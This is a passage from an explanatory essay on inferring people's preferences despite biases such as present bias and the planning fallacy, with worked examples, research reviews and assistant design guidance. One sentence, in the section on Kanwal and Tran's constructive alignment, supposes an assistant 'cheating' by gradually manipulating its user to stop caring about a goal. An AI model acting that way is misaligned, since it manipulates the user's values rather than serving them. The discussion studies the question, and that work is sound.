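| Present bias | 50% | 71% | 100% |
| Doubt about the jab | 50% | 86% | 50% |

The bonus identifies the present-biased person, but it doesn't separate dislike from doubt. For that, the observer has to ask.

Economists have for years tried to infer the discount factor from things that affect people's future but not their present enjoyment or use of a product. For example, the price at which students expect to resell a textbook doesn't affect how useful the book is now, and the quality of games due next year doesn't affect how much fun a console is today. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proved that such cases usually only narrow the discount factor down to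 a finite set of values, if one excludes values very close to 1.

Several values of γ can remain because different values can make the same offer equally attractive. For example, an offer that brings a gift worth 12 in the next step and a fee of 10 in the step after is worth 12γ − 10γ² now. For γ = 0.4 that is 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2, and for γ = 0.8 it is 9.6 − 6.4 = 3.2. A very impatient person and a fairly patient one would respond in the same way, because the impatient person cares less about both the gift and the fee. A second offer with different timing could distinguish them. Abbring and Daljord also found that some simpler problems, such as deciding when to stop an activity for good, leave only one possible value.

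Many researchers had cited Magnac and Thesmar for the stronger claim that such a variable completely determines the discount factor. But Magnac and Thesmar's proof relies on a different condition, about the difference in value between two rather artificial sequences of choices, and real cases that meet this condition are hard to find.

Present bias adds another unknown. In 2015 Hanming Fang and Yang Wang used variables of this kind to study partly naive present bias in women's decisions about having mammograms, and offered a proof that their method could determine the discounting parameters. Abbring and Daljord later argued that Fang and Wang's main claim had no bearing on the model and that the proof was incorrect and incomplete. However, Abbring and colleagues think the model may still be identifiable.

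Their own result covers sophisticated people. With two suitable variables, only a finite number of combinations of β and δ fit the data, each with its own set of rewards. They say the method doesn't easily extend to naive people, although Aprajit Mahajan and colleagues have found a solution for partly naive people in a model with three periods.

Even when only one combination fits, it can be very hard to estimate. Someone with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.9 gives the next step a weight of 0.72, and so does someone with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.8. Their weights differ only from the second step onwards, where they are 0.65 and 0.58. In simulations, Abbring and colleagues could estimate the product of β and δ precisely, but not the two separately. They suggest looking at whether people pay to restrict their own later choices. That evidence also has problems, since many gym members accepted both contracts to exercise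 more and contracts to exercise less.

All these methods need an assumption about beliefs. The usual one is *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the actual results. The observer can then measure how long papers take and assume that the student knows this. That assumption is false when the student commits the planning fallacy, and it leads to the same false conclusion about the late student as in the last section.

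An observer who knows the rewards can sometimes infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust mention a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. Servers presumably want to win the game, so the direction of their serves shows what they believe about their chances. It is less obvious what the late student wants, so the student's beliefs are harder to infer.

### Asking for a predicted finishing date

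Many combinations of preferences and expectations can explain the same choices. For this reason, the economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that economists should measure people's expectations instead of assuming them, by asking people how likely they think various outcomes are. Economists had traditionally distrusted such answers and preferred to rely on what people do.

The observer can learn much about why the student is late by asking one question when the student starts, 14 days before the deadline: when will the paper be finished? A student who underestimates the work will say by the deadline. A student who knows how long it takes and doesn't mind being late will behave the same way but say six days after the deadline.

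The observer can then redo the calculation with the student's belief in place of the true figure. If the student expects to finish in 14 days, starting 20 days ahead seems to them a waste of six days, however much they hate being late. So the observer no longer has reason to infer from their choice that their loss from lateness is at most 6. The observer can infer only that a punctual paper is worth at least 14 to the student, because otherwise they would not have written it. The observer still doesn't know that the loss from lateness is 30.

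An observer can learn more by asking the student for probabilities. In the version where the length of the work varies, the student starts on the day when the loss from being late, multiplied by how much one more day reduces the chance of being late, equals 1. The observer can ask how large that reduction is and divide 1 by the answer to find the loss. A student who loses 30 by being late would answer about 3.3 percentage points, and 1/0.033 is about 30. The observer who ignored the student's mistaken belief estimated the loss at 12.6.

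For this to work, the student's forecast only has to be what they believe when they decide, even if it is wrong. The observer needs to measure the overconfidence that Buehler and colleagues found in students.

A predicted finish date doesn't show which belief is false, since the naive translator also predicts dates that are too early. An observer can find out by also asking when the person will start and how many hours they will need.

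People's statements are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too. With a suitable planner, even a student who doesn't care about deadlines would promise to meet every one. Asking people helps only if the observer assumes that they mostly say what they expect. That assumption is reasonable for students, whose optimism seems sincere, but much less safe for someone trying to get a railway approved.

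## Algorithms that infer biases and preferences together

Behaviour alone isn't enough to tell a bias from a preference, so every algorithm that infers both has to assume something about people. Researchers have tried limiting the possible biases to a short list, first studying people on tasks where the observer already knows the rewards, and assuming that people plan fairly well.

### Alice and the doughnut shops

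Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers someone's preferences, beliefs and biases from the routes they take to lunch. It takes a map of a small grid of streets with several restaurants, and one or more of the person's routes. It outputs a probability for every combination of five things: how much the person values each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how steeply they discount (k), how reliably they choose the better option (α), and whether they are naive or sophisticated, or don't discount at all.

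The program works out these probabilities with Bayes' rule, starting from the assumption that all values within certain ranges are equally likely. To find how likely each such person would be to take the observed route, it has to simulate their planning:

value of an action = reward/(1 + k × delay) + expected value of what follows

The delay is the number of steps from the present. When the program simulates the choices a person expects to make later, it keeps increasing the delay for a naive person and resets it to zero for a sophisticated one.

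In the main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and stops there instead. The shop has another branch closer to where she started. Her route is a mistake whichever she prefers, because she should have gone to the closer branch for doughnuts or continued to the café. A naive discounter could easily make this mistake.

Some invented numbers show what an observer can learn from this. Suppose k = 1 and doughnuts are worth 10 to Alice. At the start, the closer branch is 5 steps away and the café 8. Five steps later, the second branch is 1 step away and the café 3. Alice sets out for the café only if

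value of the café/9 > 10/6

so it must be worth more than 15 to her. She turns off at the second branch only if

value of the café/4 < 10/2

so it must be worth less than 20. Although Alice ate doughnuts, the observer can conclude that she values the café more.

Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated. She foresees that she would stop at the second branch, so she takes a longer route to avoid it. If that route takes 10 steps, she prefers it to the closer doughnut shop when the café is worth more than about 18.3. If the café were worth more than 20, she would know she could resist the doughnuts and would take the short route.

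Another possible explanation for Beth's detour is that she was heading for a noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The program keeps both explanations. If Beth believed the noodle shop was open, her route is evidence that she likes noodles, but it isn't evidence either way if she knew the shop was closed.

In one test, a person makes three trips, eating doughnuts twice and reaching the café once, by Beth's detour. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. A version that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the café trip as noise. The 0.59 is not far above one half, and it depends on the starting assumptions, rising if very noisy choices are assumed to be less likely.

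### Comparing the program with human judges

Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate beliefs. They had also seen two earlier trips that suggested the walker preferred the café. They thought the most plausible explanations were that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it.

In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's, without being given this background. They favoured false beliefs, such as Alice not knowing about the closer branch, and ordinary preferences, such as her liking the second one better, over temptation. The program also found temptation less likely here, because temptation explains the routes only if the café's value falls within a narrow range. The program and the participants agreed on the three most likely explanations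 for each route, but there were only four kinds to rank, so this was an easy test.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 27 of them (54 per cent) inferred a preference for the café. That majority is too small to show that most people agree with the program, but the result does show that many people don't simply count choices.

These experiments show that the program's conclusions resemble those of human observers, who can make the same mistakes. Alice and Beth are invented, so the experiments can't test whether the program finds anyone's true preferences.

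### Inferring false beliefs from known rewards

The method in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) is the closest to what the planning fallacy requires. It applies to people who want sensible things and plan well but are wrong about what their actions do. For example, someone who steers badly on an icy road may expect the car to grip.

The method has two stages. In the first, the observer watches a person do tasks whose rewards the observer already knows, and looks for the beliefs that make the person's actions most likely under the Boltzmann formula. In the second, the observer watches the person do new tasks and infers the rewards as usual, but uses the beliefs from the first stage in place of the facts.

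Watching someone do one known task isn't enough to infer their beliefs. If a player always steers towards the same landing pad, the observer could explain all of the player's actions by supposing the player believes that every button leads to the pad. Watching the player aim for several different pads rules this out. Assuming that people's beliefs resemble reality to some extent can also help.

Reddy and colleagues tested the full two-stage method on simulated people who moved around a grid with the controls mixed up, so that the "left" button might move them down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that these people understood the controls, learned the wrong rewards. It learned accurate rewards when it used the inferred beliefs about the controls instead. A different method, which tried to infer beliefs and rewards at the same time, did better than chance but much worse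 than the two-stage method.

They also tested the first stage on 12 real people playing Lunar Lander. The players' actions best fit a slower version of the game. To help them, the researchers had the computer work out where each button press would have taken the spacecraft in the slower game, then choose the real action that came closest to that result. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

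This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs are useful, but weaker evidence that the players held them. Someone who understands the game but reacts slowly might play the same way. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the physics but plan with a simpler version because the real physics is too hard to calculate. The help also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which may have made landing easier whatever the players believed.

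### What misjudged durations would require

The same two stages could work for deadlines. In one version of the late student's problem, the work takes 20 days on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and each extra day of head start carries a penalty of 1. The observer knows that on some assignments the student's penalty for lateness is 30. On those assignments, a student with correct beliefs would start 26.6 days ahead. If the student starts 20.6 days ahead instead, the observer can infer that the student expects the work to take 14 days on average.

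The next assignment has an unknown penalty for lateness, and the student starts it 22 days before the deadline. Given the student's belief that the average is 14 days, this start date implies a penalty of about 45. An observer who assumed the student knew the true average would infer a penalty of only 13.6.

Real deadlines would be harder to handle. Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's beliefs stay the same from task to task, but the error in the student studies varied a lot between tasks. The observer would need to estimate the error separately for each kind of work, or have a rule for how it changes with the size of the task. Beliefs also change during a task, as when a student notices halfway through that they are behind.

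A more basic problem is that the method attributes every late start to a false belief about the work, even if the person is a naive procrastinator. Records of hours worked and predicted starting dates would help distinguish the two causes.

The program that Evans and colleagues wrote allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting together, but the people it simulates update their beliefs correctly when they see new evidence. This limits how well it can model deadlines, because a simulated student who had turned in ten papers late would no longer commit the planning fallacy.

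### Learning the planner from data

Both methods need someone to specify in advance what kind of mistake people make. Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this in 2019 by having a neural network learn the planner from examples. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Once it has learned how a person turns rewards into behaviour, the observer can use it to find the rewards that best explain what the person did on another map.

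Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar maps. They then tried two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm:

- The observer knows the person's rewards on some maps. Algorithm 1 learns the planner from 7,000 such examples, then infers the rewards on 1,000 others.
- The person is close to optimal. Algorithm 2 first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 examples with unknown rewards.

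They tested the algorithms on simulated demonstrators moving around small grids. Some were optimal, and others were naive or sophisticated discounters, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each kind also had a noisy version. To score an algorithm, they planned optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measured what share of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The table gives some of these scores as percentages, alongside those of networks built on the assumption that the demonstrator was optimal or noisily rational.

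| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisily rational | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Naive discounter, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |

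On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network was a poor substitute for exact planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, the learned planners earned about 87 per cent of the maximum reward, while an exact model of optimal planning earned 98 per cent. The same model earned 96 per cent when the demonstrator was a naive discounter without noise, more than either algorithm, although it was wrong about how that demonstrator planned. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can still work well if the demonstrator eventually reaches the best place on the map. When the naive discounter was noisy, the exact model earned only 48 per cent.

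The overconfident demonstrators come closest to the planning fallacy, because they overestimate the probability of each move's most likely result. With these demonstrators, the learned planners at best slightly outperformed the better of the two fixed assumptions.

The experiment also illustrates the impossibility theorem, because the version of Algorithm 2 that predicted behaviour best had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. Without the initial training on an optimal planner, the algorithm inferred rewards that earned just 2.6 per cent of the maximum. Yet on new maps it correctly predicted 72 per cent of an optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the full version.

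Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the time being, observers would need a compromise between learning everything from data and relying on known biases. Better networks may have narrowed the gap between these approaches since 2019, but few people would let an observer watch them do thousands of similar tasks.

### When a bias reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a bias can reveal what a person wants, and not only hide it, if the observer knows what the bias is.

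In the example of Alice's streets, suppose the observer knows that doughnuts are worth 10 to someone and that the café is worth 12, 17 or 25. A person who doesn't discount goes to the café in all three cases, so the observer can't tell from their route which value is right. A naive discounter with k = 1 goes to the closer doughnut shop if the café is worth 12, stops at the second one if it is worth 17, and reaches the café if it is worth 25. An observer who knows about the discounting can therefore infer the value from where the person eats. But an observer who doesn't know about it will see someone who values the café at 12 buy doughnuts and conclude that they like doughnuts better.

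Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including hyperbolic discounting and optimism, in 20 small random environments. An observer with the correct model inferred rewards better from irrational people than from perfectly rational ones, for every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses. When the observer saw 30 actions, optimism was the most helpful of the eight kinds.

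Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whichever reward function they had, so watching them removed almost none of the observer's uncertainty about it. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them removed about half of the uncertainty. Chan and colleagues suggest teaching people to act short-sightedly when they show a robot what they want.

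The comparison somewhat favours irrational people, because it uses each bias at its most informative strength, and many other strengths made inference worse. Perfectly rational people also reveal unusually little, since their choices show only what they like best. Even choices with ordinary random noise were more informative than perfectly rational ones. In the tea example, the occasional coffees show how strong the preference for tea is.

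Observers who wrongly treated a biased person as noisily rational often did worse than if they had made no inference at all. But in many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even an observer who mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another did better than one who ignored short-sightedness. This is encouraging for inferring preferences from how people handle deadlines, because psychologists know much more about the direction of people's errors than about their exact size.

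### Foresight that changes with the situation

Newer work has applied some of these ideas to real people instead of simulated ones. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. Their method, SC-AIRL, infers a reward function together with how far ahead people look in each situation.

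The method trains several artificial road users that share one reward function but add up rewards over different distances, such as 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps. Each uses a rough learned estimate of the rewards beyond its distance. A second network classifies actions as coming from the artificial road users or the participants, and the method adjusts the rewards and the road users until the two sets of actions are hard to distinguish. Finally, it finds which mixture of road users best matches the participants in each situation.

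The table shows how often each method predicted the participants' exact action in episodes it had not seen before.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mixture fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture that varies by situation (SC-AIRL) | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

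Allowing for limited foresight clearly improved the predictions, and letting the amount of foresight vary by situation improved them further. It's less clear that the inferred preferences improved. The inferred rewards were fairly similar to those from the standard method, with average correlations of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Plain imitation predicted people's actions even better without inferring any preferences, so better predictions don't show that the inferred preferences are more accurate.

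Kim and colleagues also checked the inferred foresight against people's anxiety and impulsivity. Participants whose foresight varied less between situations reported more anxiety (correlation −0.30), but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for task performance. On the motorway, more impulsive people changed their foresight more when another car was close. But the measure of this change came out quite differently when the researchers retrained the method, so the evidence for the link with impulsivity is weak.

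Looking only a few seconds ahead is also different from hyperbolic discounting. SC-AIRL doesn't model naive or sophisticated planners, or false beliefs about how long things take.

Other researchers have tried to infer different parts of the planner. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* presents a way to infer which objects a person tends to overlook. Its large-scale test used driving scenes recorded by the car company Waymo, but the drivers were trained programs. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to infer how a person's beliefs change, based on what they see and do. It treats the beliefs as hidden because there is usually no record of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives a method for estimating the shape of a person's discount function from their decisions in continuous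 time.

### People who are still learning

All the methods above that infer rewards assume the person has a settled way of planning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, from a group at Berkeley, is about what an observer can infer while people are still finding out what they like or how things work. It contains proofs but no experiments.

The first kind of learner in the paper makes fewer and fewer serious mistakes, so their average loss shrinks to zero. An observer can do almost as well by assuming that the learner's most recent choice is best. But no method lets the observer reliably find out how much the learner values the alternatives. Someone who drinks tea every day may love tea and hate coffee, or may like both equally.

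The second kind of learner chooses noisily, following the Boltzmann formula, while its estimates of the rewards approach the truth. The observer can infer values from how often the learner has chosen each option, as in the tea example. If the learner improves fast enough, early mistakes matter less as the record grows, and the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices.

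These guarantees don't cover the planning fallacy, because they require people's errors to fade with experience.

### What researchers have tested on people

| Work | What it infers or assumes about the planner | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Infers beliefs, discounting and foresight about oneself | Human judges explained the routes of invented people |
| Reddy and colleagues | Infers false beliefs about what actions do | 12 people played a game with known rewards |
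| Shah and colleagues | Learns the whole planner | None |
| Chan and colleagues | Assumes that the observer knows the bias | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Infers how far ahead people look | 99 people took part in simulated traffic |
| *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* | Assumes that errors fade with experience | None |

None of this work has shown that an algorithm recovers a real person's unknown preferences more accurately by allowing for a bias. Chan and colleagues explain that this is hard to test because researchers can't check an inferred reward function without knowing the true one. They can usually learn the true one only from the person's behaviour or statements, and interpreting those requires the same doubtful assumptions about biases. Tests on simulated people avoid this problem because researchers choose the reward function themselves.

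Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by paying participants according to a schedule hidden from the algorithm. The payments don't capture everything participants care about, but experimenters can check the algorithm's result against them.

None of these methods has been tested on the planning fallacy. Shah and colleagues use it to introduce the problem, but their experiments contain no deadlines or misjudged durations. A direct test could build on Buehler's tutorial experiment. Researchers would set different penalties for lateness, tell the algorithm about only some of them, and see whether it could infer the rest from when students started. Half the students could be required to work in fixed daily sessions, for instance, so that they had no present reason to delay. This would help to separate misjudging how long the work will take from putting it off.

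## Which of a person's conflicting wishes should count

A student who thinks a paper takes 14 days when it takes 20 is wrong about a fact. The student may be hard to convince beforehand, but nobody disputes the mistake once the paper is late, and the student would have been glad to know sooner. Someone who resolved last month to save money but wants to spend it today may have every fact right, and more information won't help an assistant decide which of the two wishes to serve.

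In an interview for *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), Owain Evans, who helped write the program that explained Alice's walk to lunch, imagines someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute offer to party with a friend. Evans asks, "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?"

Suppose the effort of cleaning tonight counts as −2 for this person, a clean house tomorrow is worth 9, and the party tonight is worth 5. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, cleaning is worth −2 + 4.5 = 2.5 to them this evening, which is less than 5, so they go to the party. A week ago, cleaning and the party were both in the future, so β halved every value. Cleaning was then worth 0.5 × (−2 + 9) = 3.5 and the party 2.5, so they were sincere when they promised to clean.

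But the invitation also gives the person new information. Someone with no present bias would break the promise too if the party were worth 8, because cleaning is worth only 7. A friend could have told the two people apart by asking each of them a week earlier whether they would want to go if this invitation came. The unbiased person would have said yes, and the present-biased person would have said no. The present-biased person's wishes did change, but that doesn't show that the later wish was a mistake.

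### Giving the long-run view the last word

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge such cases from a *long-run perspective*. They imagine the person before the first day, with nothing to decide yet and no reason to favour one day over another. From that perspective, cleaning is worth 7 and the party 5, so going to the party is a loss of 2. The main argument for this standard is that the person shares its view of tonight on every day except today.

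Under a more cautious standard, one outcome is better than another only if the person prefers it at every moment. In the earlier example, the naive person must miss one of four films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, to write a report, and ends up missing the best. Writing in week 1 would have been better by this standard, since even in that week, losing 3 immediately feels less bad than losing 13 later, which feels like 6.5. But neither week 1 nor week 2 is better than the other by this standard, because in week 1 the person would rather wait, and from week 2 onwards they would rather have finished already. Under the long-run view, week 1 is better, and O'Donoghue and Rabin find the more cautious standard too strict to be much use.

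Choosing in advance doesn't guarantee good judgement. A week before a party, the person may not appreciate how much they would enjoy seeing their friend. Experiments on present bias show that choices change as the date approaches, but they don't show which choice was wiser. If people foresee the future imprecisely, as Gabaix and Laibson propose, the later choice is better informed.

Hyperbolic discounting also raises a technical difficulty, because a person's verdict depends heavily on how far in advance they give it. With β-δ discounting, they would give the same verdict on every earlier day. For the gym member with k = 1, exercise costs 16 and brings a benefit of 30 one step later. The table shows the most they would agree to pay at the gym door to make sure they exercised, depending on when they were asked.

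| When the person decides | Most they would pay at the door |
|---|---|
| At the gym door | −1 |
| One step earlier | 4 |
| Two steps earlier | 6.5 |
| Ten steps earlier | 11.5 |
| Very far in advance | nearly 14 |

The minus sign means that at the door they would need to be paid 1 to go in. Anyone who thinks the long-run preference should count still has to choose which of the other rows represents it. The usual choice is the last row, which leaves out the delay entirely, but hardly anybody plans that far ahead.

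### Setting aside only the mistakes

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel rank options without giving priority to choices made at any particular time. They count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the timing or setting. When choices conflict, they leave the options unranked. For the gym member, the value of exercise then ranges from −1 to almost 14. This range reflects the conflict in the member's choices, but because it includes zero, it gives an assistant little help in deciding whether to suggest a visit.

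To narrow the range, Bernheim and Rangel discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding of the options. They want evidence of the misunderstanding from outside the choice itself, for example about what the person noticed or remembered. Their approach excludes Sam's spoonful of wasabi, because Sam thought it was avocado, and the student's late start, because the student misjudged the work. This leaves the choices Sam and the student would make if they knew the facts.

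Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in 2008 that behaviour can reveal mistakes as well as preferences. Suppose the student will pay up to $8 for a bet that returns $10 if their paper is on time. If the student values small sums at face value, they think they have about an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time. If papers started that late are never on time, the observer has measured the mistake without trusting what the student says. The method is imperfect because the bet gives the student another reason to finish, and someone who distrusts their own willpower might buy it as an incentive.

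A similar bet could not settle the party case, because no later event would show who had won. The partygoer knew what cleaning involved and what they had promised, so both choices would remain after any mistakes were corrected, and the standard does not determine which one should count.

Procrastination falls somewhere between the student and the partygoer. The naive translator believes the job will get done tomorrow, and an observer can check that this is false. Suppose someone convinces the translator that it's today or never. With β = 0.9, doing the job today is worth 2.8 to them, so they do it, and correcting the mistake has resolved the problem. With β = 0.5, it is worth −2, so they refuse even though they now know the truth. They would still like the job to be done tomorrow, which is worth 2 to them, so their wishes conflict even after the mistake is corrected.

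People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so identifying one requires the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. And if some optimistic beliefs are pleasant illusions that leave people better off, correcting mistakes won't benefit everyone.

### Whether there is a consistent chooser inside

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reject attempts to find a person's true preferences by correcting their choices for mistakes. They think economists who do this picture a human being as a rational agent inside a faulty shell of limited attention, memory and willpower. On this picture, removing the shell should reveal the agent's consistent preferences. Infante and colleagues argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe such an agent exists.

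"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" discusses a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. There may be no answer to which one the customer would choose if they made no errors of reasoning. Perhaps the sight of cake makes them want cake. That isn't a false belief or a slip in logic, so someone with perfect intelligence and memory could feel it too. Similarly, a flawless thinker might want a clean house on Monday and a party on Saturday.

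This seems right about the cake but less convincing about the smoker. A smoker who asks a doctor for nicotine patches is siding with the wish to quit and trying to get rid of the craving. To respect that, an assistant needs only evidence that the smoker disowns the craving, not a belief that the smoker has a complete and consistent hidden ranking of wishes. The partygoer may disown neither wish, and wake up both sorry about the house and glad to have gone.

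Robert Sugden proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people to satisfy whatever preferences they turn out to have. An assistant built on this idea would leave both cleaning and the party open, without asking which was the real wish. People who want fewer options are a problem for this proposal, such as the sophisticated gym member who will join only if there is a charge for staying away. The problem is less serious if such people are rare, and in the experiment on unpleasant work, almost nobody would pay to bind themselves.

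### A standard for the helper

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for an AI system. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values when they need to choose, so a change of preference isn't an error in measuring a fixed one. If someone's preferences conflict from one context to another, it's unclear what it would mean to match them.

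Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to the usual kind of reward function, which values each situation separately and so can't express a preference that stretches over time. The partygoer may not care much about dust but may care about keeping their word, and whether tonight counts as keeping it depends on what they said last week. Because some wishes may not be comparable, the researchers suggest models that leave certain pairs of options unranked. They accept inferred rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to compare everything by a single measure.

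"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes holding a general assistant to the standard of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. This helps with the party example. A good human assistant would mention the promise once and then call a taxi if the person still wanted to go, without needing a theory of which wish was authentic. But we recognise good assistants partly by how they handle cases like this one, so the standard can't be the only source of the answer. It also matters who sets the standard, and at present the companies that build assistants write their own.

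Another proposal is to rely on what people say they value instead of what they do. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue that people are fairly good at stating rational principles but bad at acting on them. They therefore prefer to build AI systems on explicit principles, not on observed behaviour, whose biases don't shrink as the sample grows. They cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which the preferences people showed in conversation with language models differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey.

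With deadlines, though, the bias is often in what people say they will do. Most students in the 1994 experiments missed the dates they had named. People also state their principles when they aren't facing a particular temptation, so an assistant that follows those principles in effect adopts the long-run view, with the same weaknesses.

An assistant can also influence what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Interaction with AI is one of the things that can change all four. An assistant could therefore cheat by gradually making its user stop caring about the house. The conflict between cleaning and parties would end, and every remaining wish would be satisfied. Kanwal and Tran want any such change to be free of manipulation and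 endorsed by the person on reflection. Much depends on the condition against manipulation, because someone whose values have changed may well endorse the change.

### Feeds that read impulse as preference

Software already favors some of a person's conflicting wishes over others, mostly without anyone having argued for the choice. For example, a social media feed that shows people whatever they are most likely to click, watch or share favors what they want in the moment.

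Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), model a platform that aims to make its users better off but can observe only how much they use it. Each user has an impulsive side, which keeps watching whatever appeals to it, and a reflective side, which considers whether the time is well spent.

In a simplified example, someone opens an app to watch a video message from a friend, which is worth 5 to them. Every further video wastes a little time and is worth −0.3. After each video, there is some chance they watch another on impulse. If that chance is 90 per cent, they watch an average of nine videos beyond the one they came for.

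| Chance that impulse adds another video | Videos per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 94% | about 17 | 0.3 |
| 95% | 20 | −0.7 |

As the platform makes its videos harder to resist, viewing rises from 5 to 17 a visit, and if viewing is taken as a measure of preference, the platform appears to be serving its users better. In the last row, the visit is no longer worth making. A user who foresees this deletes the app, and viewing falls to zero. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's full model, engagement also climbs steadily until people suddenly quit. A naive user never quits, because they expect to watch only the message each time.

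More viewing isn't always bad. If the platform had improved its videos until each extra one was worth +0.1, a visit of 20 videos would be worth 6.9. A log of 20 viewed videos therefore looks the same whether the viewer is delighted or trapped.

Field evidence suggests that what people engage with on impulse differs from what they say they want, mainly for particular kinds of content. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm picked for about 800 users in early 2023 with the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62 per cent of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, against 52 per cent of the newest ones. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked, and said that its selection made them feel worse about their political opponents.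 Over all posts, however, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices.

Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers, because users wanted to see less from the other side.

Building a feed on people's considered wishes and seeing how they like it would provide better evidence. Khambatta and colleagues did this in 2023 with 6,488 participants. Some received recommendations based on what they actually wanted, and others received recommendations based on what they wished they wanted. The second group clicked somewhat less, but they felt better off, thought their time was better spent and were willing to pay more for the service. These benefits were self-reported in a single experiment, and people may overrate a service that appeals to their ideals.

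Impulse doesn't explain all heavy use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated in *Digital Addiction* (2022) that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. Another cause is that everyone else uses it. Bursztyn and colleagues reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) that, on average, American students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks on their own, but would pay $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up. A student with these preferences uses the app deliberately and still wishes it didn't exist. An observer who attributed the hours to weak willpower would be wrong, and a personal screen limit wouldn't help.

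Davey retells a better-known story, in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci watched videos of Trump rallies for research and found white nationalist videos in her autoplay queue. One person's queue can't show what the system usually does or what its users want.

### What two companies ask of their assistants

Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT receive requests in words, so they have more evidence of what a person wants than a feed does. Their makers have also written down how the assistants should handle a request that conflicts with the person's deeper aim.

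*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), Anthropic's current guidance for Claude, asks the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, read "neither too literally nor too liberally", and to the final goals behind them. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. If a user asks for a bug to be fixed in a way Claude thinks is unwise, Claude should voice its concern and then fix the bug as asked.

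Askell and colleagues reject the engagement model. They observe that it's easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest "to their long-term detriment", and want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, not out of compulsion. They judge dependence by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so it's fine for Claude to write it for them. It may not be fine if they have said that they want to improve their own skills. In that case, an earlier, more general wish affects how Claude should treat the current request.

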